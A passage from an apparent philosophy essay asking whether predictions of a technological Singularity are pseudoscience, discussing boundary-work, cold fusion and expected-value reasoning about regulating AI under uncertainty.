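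Most philosophers have accepted Laudan's point that no universal criterion separates science from non-science. In a 1997 survey of 176 members of the American Philosophy of Science Association, 89% held this view. Bárdos and Tuboly agree, but describe renewed interest in looser criteria, degrees of scientific quality and the role of values. They conclude that critics should pay more attention to attitudes than to fixed rules of method.

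That conclusion suits this subject, but attitudes are hard to see, and a sincere forecaster can deceive himself. Critics should therefore look for actions that others can check, such as publishing a failed forecast or changing a model after an objection. Laudan is right that such evidence can't settle whether machines will surpass us. But most people have no time to check a growth model, and the evidence can help them decide whose calculations to trust.

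### What the label does

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked what scientists gain by separating science from non-science. He found that this *boundary-work* wins scientists authority and jobs, denies these to people they call pseudoscientists, and protects research from political interference. One of his cases was a dispute over phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, he studied more such disputes, including the one over cold fusion, and found no stable criteria behind them.

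Money often depends on whether a claim is judged scientific. The University of Utah received offers of millions of dollars for its work on cold fusion, then lost them when physicists rejected the idea. The consequences can be much worse when a government decides what counts as science. Lakatos, who had lived under communism in Hungary, recalled that the Soviet Communist Party declared Mendelian genetics pseudoscientific and persecuted the people who defended it.

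The charge that the Singularity is pseudoscience is partly boundary-work too. Horgan wanted scientists and engineers to spend their time on something else, and Ugar wants ethicists to do the same. Their opponents also have something to gain, since a company that persuades investors and governments that superintelligence is near can expect more money and attention. These motives don't show who is right, because people on either side may still have good evidence.

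Officials can often make a decision without using the label "pseudoscience". David Resnik and Kevin Elliott, whom Bárdos and Tuboly discuss, point out that a judge or a drug regulator asks whether a study is *good enough* for the purpose. The philosopher Heather Douglas adds that the purpose affects how much evidence we should demand. We need far more evidence to declare a vaccine safe than to say people could live on Neptune, because a mistake about the vaccine would do much more harm.

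Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause $100 billion of damage, and some measure would prevent all of it. The measure is worth its cost if

probability of the explosion > cost of the measure / damage prevented

A probability above one in 10,000 is enough to justify a reporting rule that costs AI companies $10 million, but taking $5 billion from cancer research requires a probability above one in twenty. A government could therefore reasonably adopt the rule and refuse to move the research money on the same evidence.

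This reasoning is easy to abuse, because someone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any expense. The formula also assumes that the measure would work, and the measure's supporters have to give evidence for that. If the reporting rule had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the damage, the probability of an explosion would have to be above 1% to justify the rule.
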